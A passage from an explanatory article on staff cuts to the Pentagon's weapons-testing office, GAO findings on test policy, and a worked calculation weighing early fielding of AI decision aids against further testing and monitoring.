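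The size of the cut depends on the starting point. Military Times counted 82 civilians before it. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts. Members of Congress put the number at 126, citing GAO's slides, in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). In GAO's table, the posts fell to 30 in June 2025 but recovered to 45 by January 2026, which the letter does not mention.

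The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. According to the letter, only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast acquisition route were on the list in February 2026. By the end of July, the department had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, so outsiders had less evidence to judge either side.

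Supporters of fast fielding have a good case. Crews without an aid make mistakes too, and delaying a good aid leaves those mistakes uncorrected. Maven's models became useful in Ukraine because developers retrained them during the war. A two-year test might also end long after developers have replaced the model being tested. DOT&E itself wants to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests to find problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix.

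Critics of the cuts don't necessarily want slower tests. In a separate report in December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for test policy, including earlier involvement of testers, repeated tests and regular input from users. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether independent testers have enough staff, skill and access to find faults that the developer missed or would prefer not to report. Faster tests need more of this capacity, because every new version adds work for testers.

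A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a unit makes 1,000 decisions a month, and an aid raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%. Three more months of testing would cost it 300 correct decisions if the aid is sound. But if the aid has a hidden fault that lowers the team's accuracy to 60%, and the unit takes six months to discover it, early fielding costs 1,200 correct decisions. If q is the chance of such a fault, and the extra tests would certainly find it, they are worthwhile when

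1,200q > 300(1 − q), or q > 20%.

If monitoring would reveal the fault within one month, fielding early would mean only 200 fewer correct decisions, and the extra tests would be worthwhile only if q were above 60%, so good monitoring is the strongest argument for fielding early. For decisions about strikes, where a single error can kill civilians, the tests would be worthwhile at a much lower chance of a fault.

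The Pentagon's monitoring looks like a weak point. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects for a report published on 14 October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Careful teams should identify risks, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the division promoting the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April. Officials who want to field an aid early because monitoring will catch its faults should first have to name who will do it.
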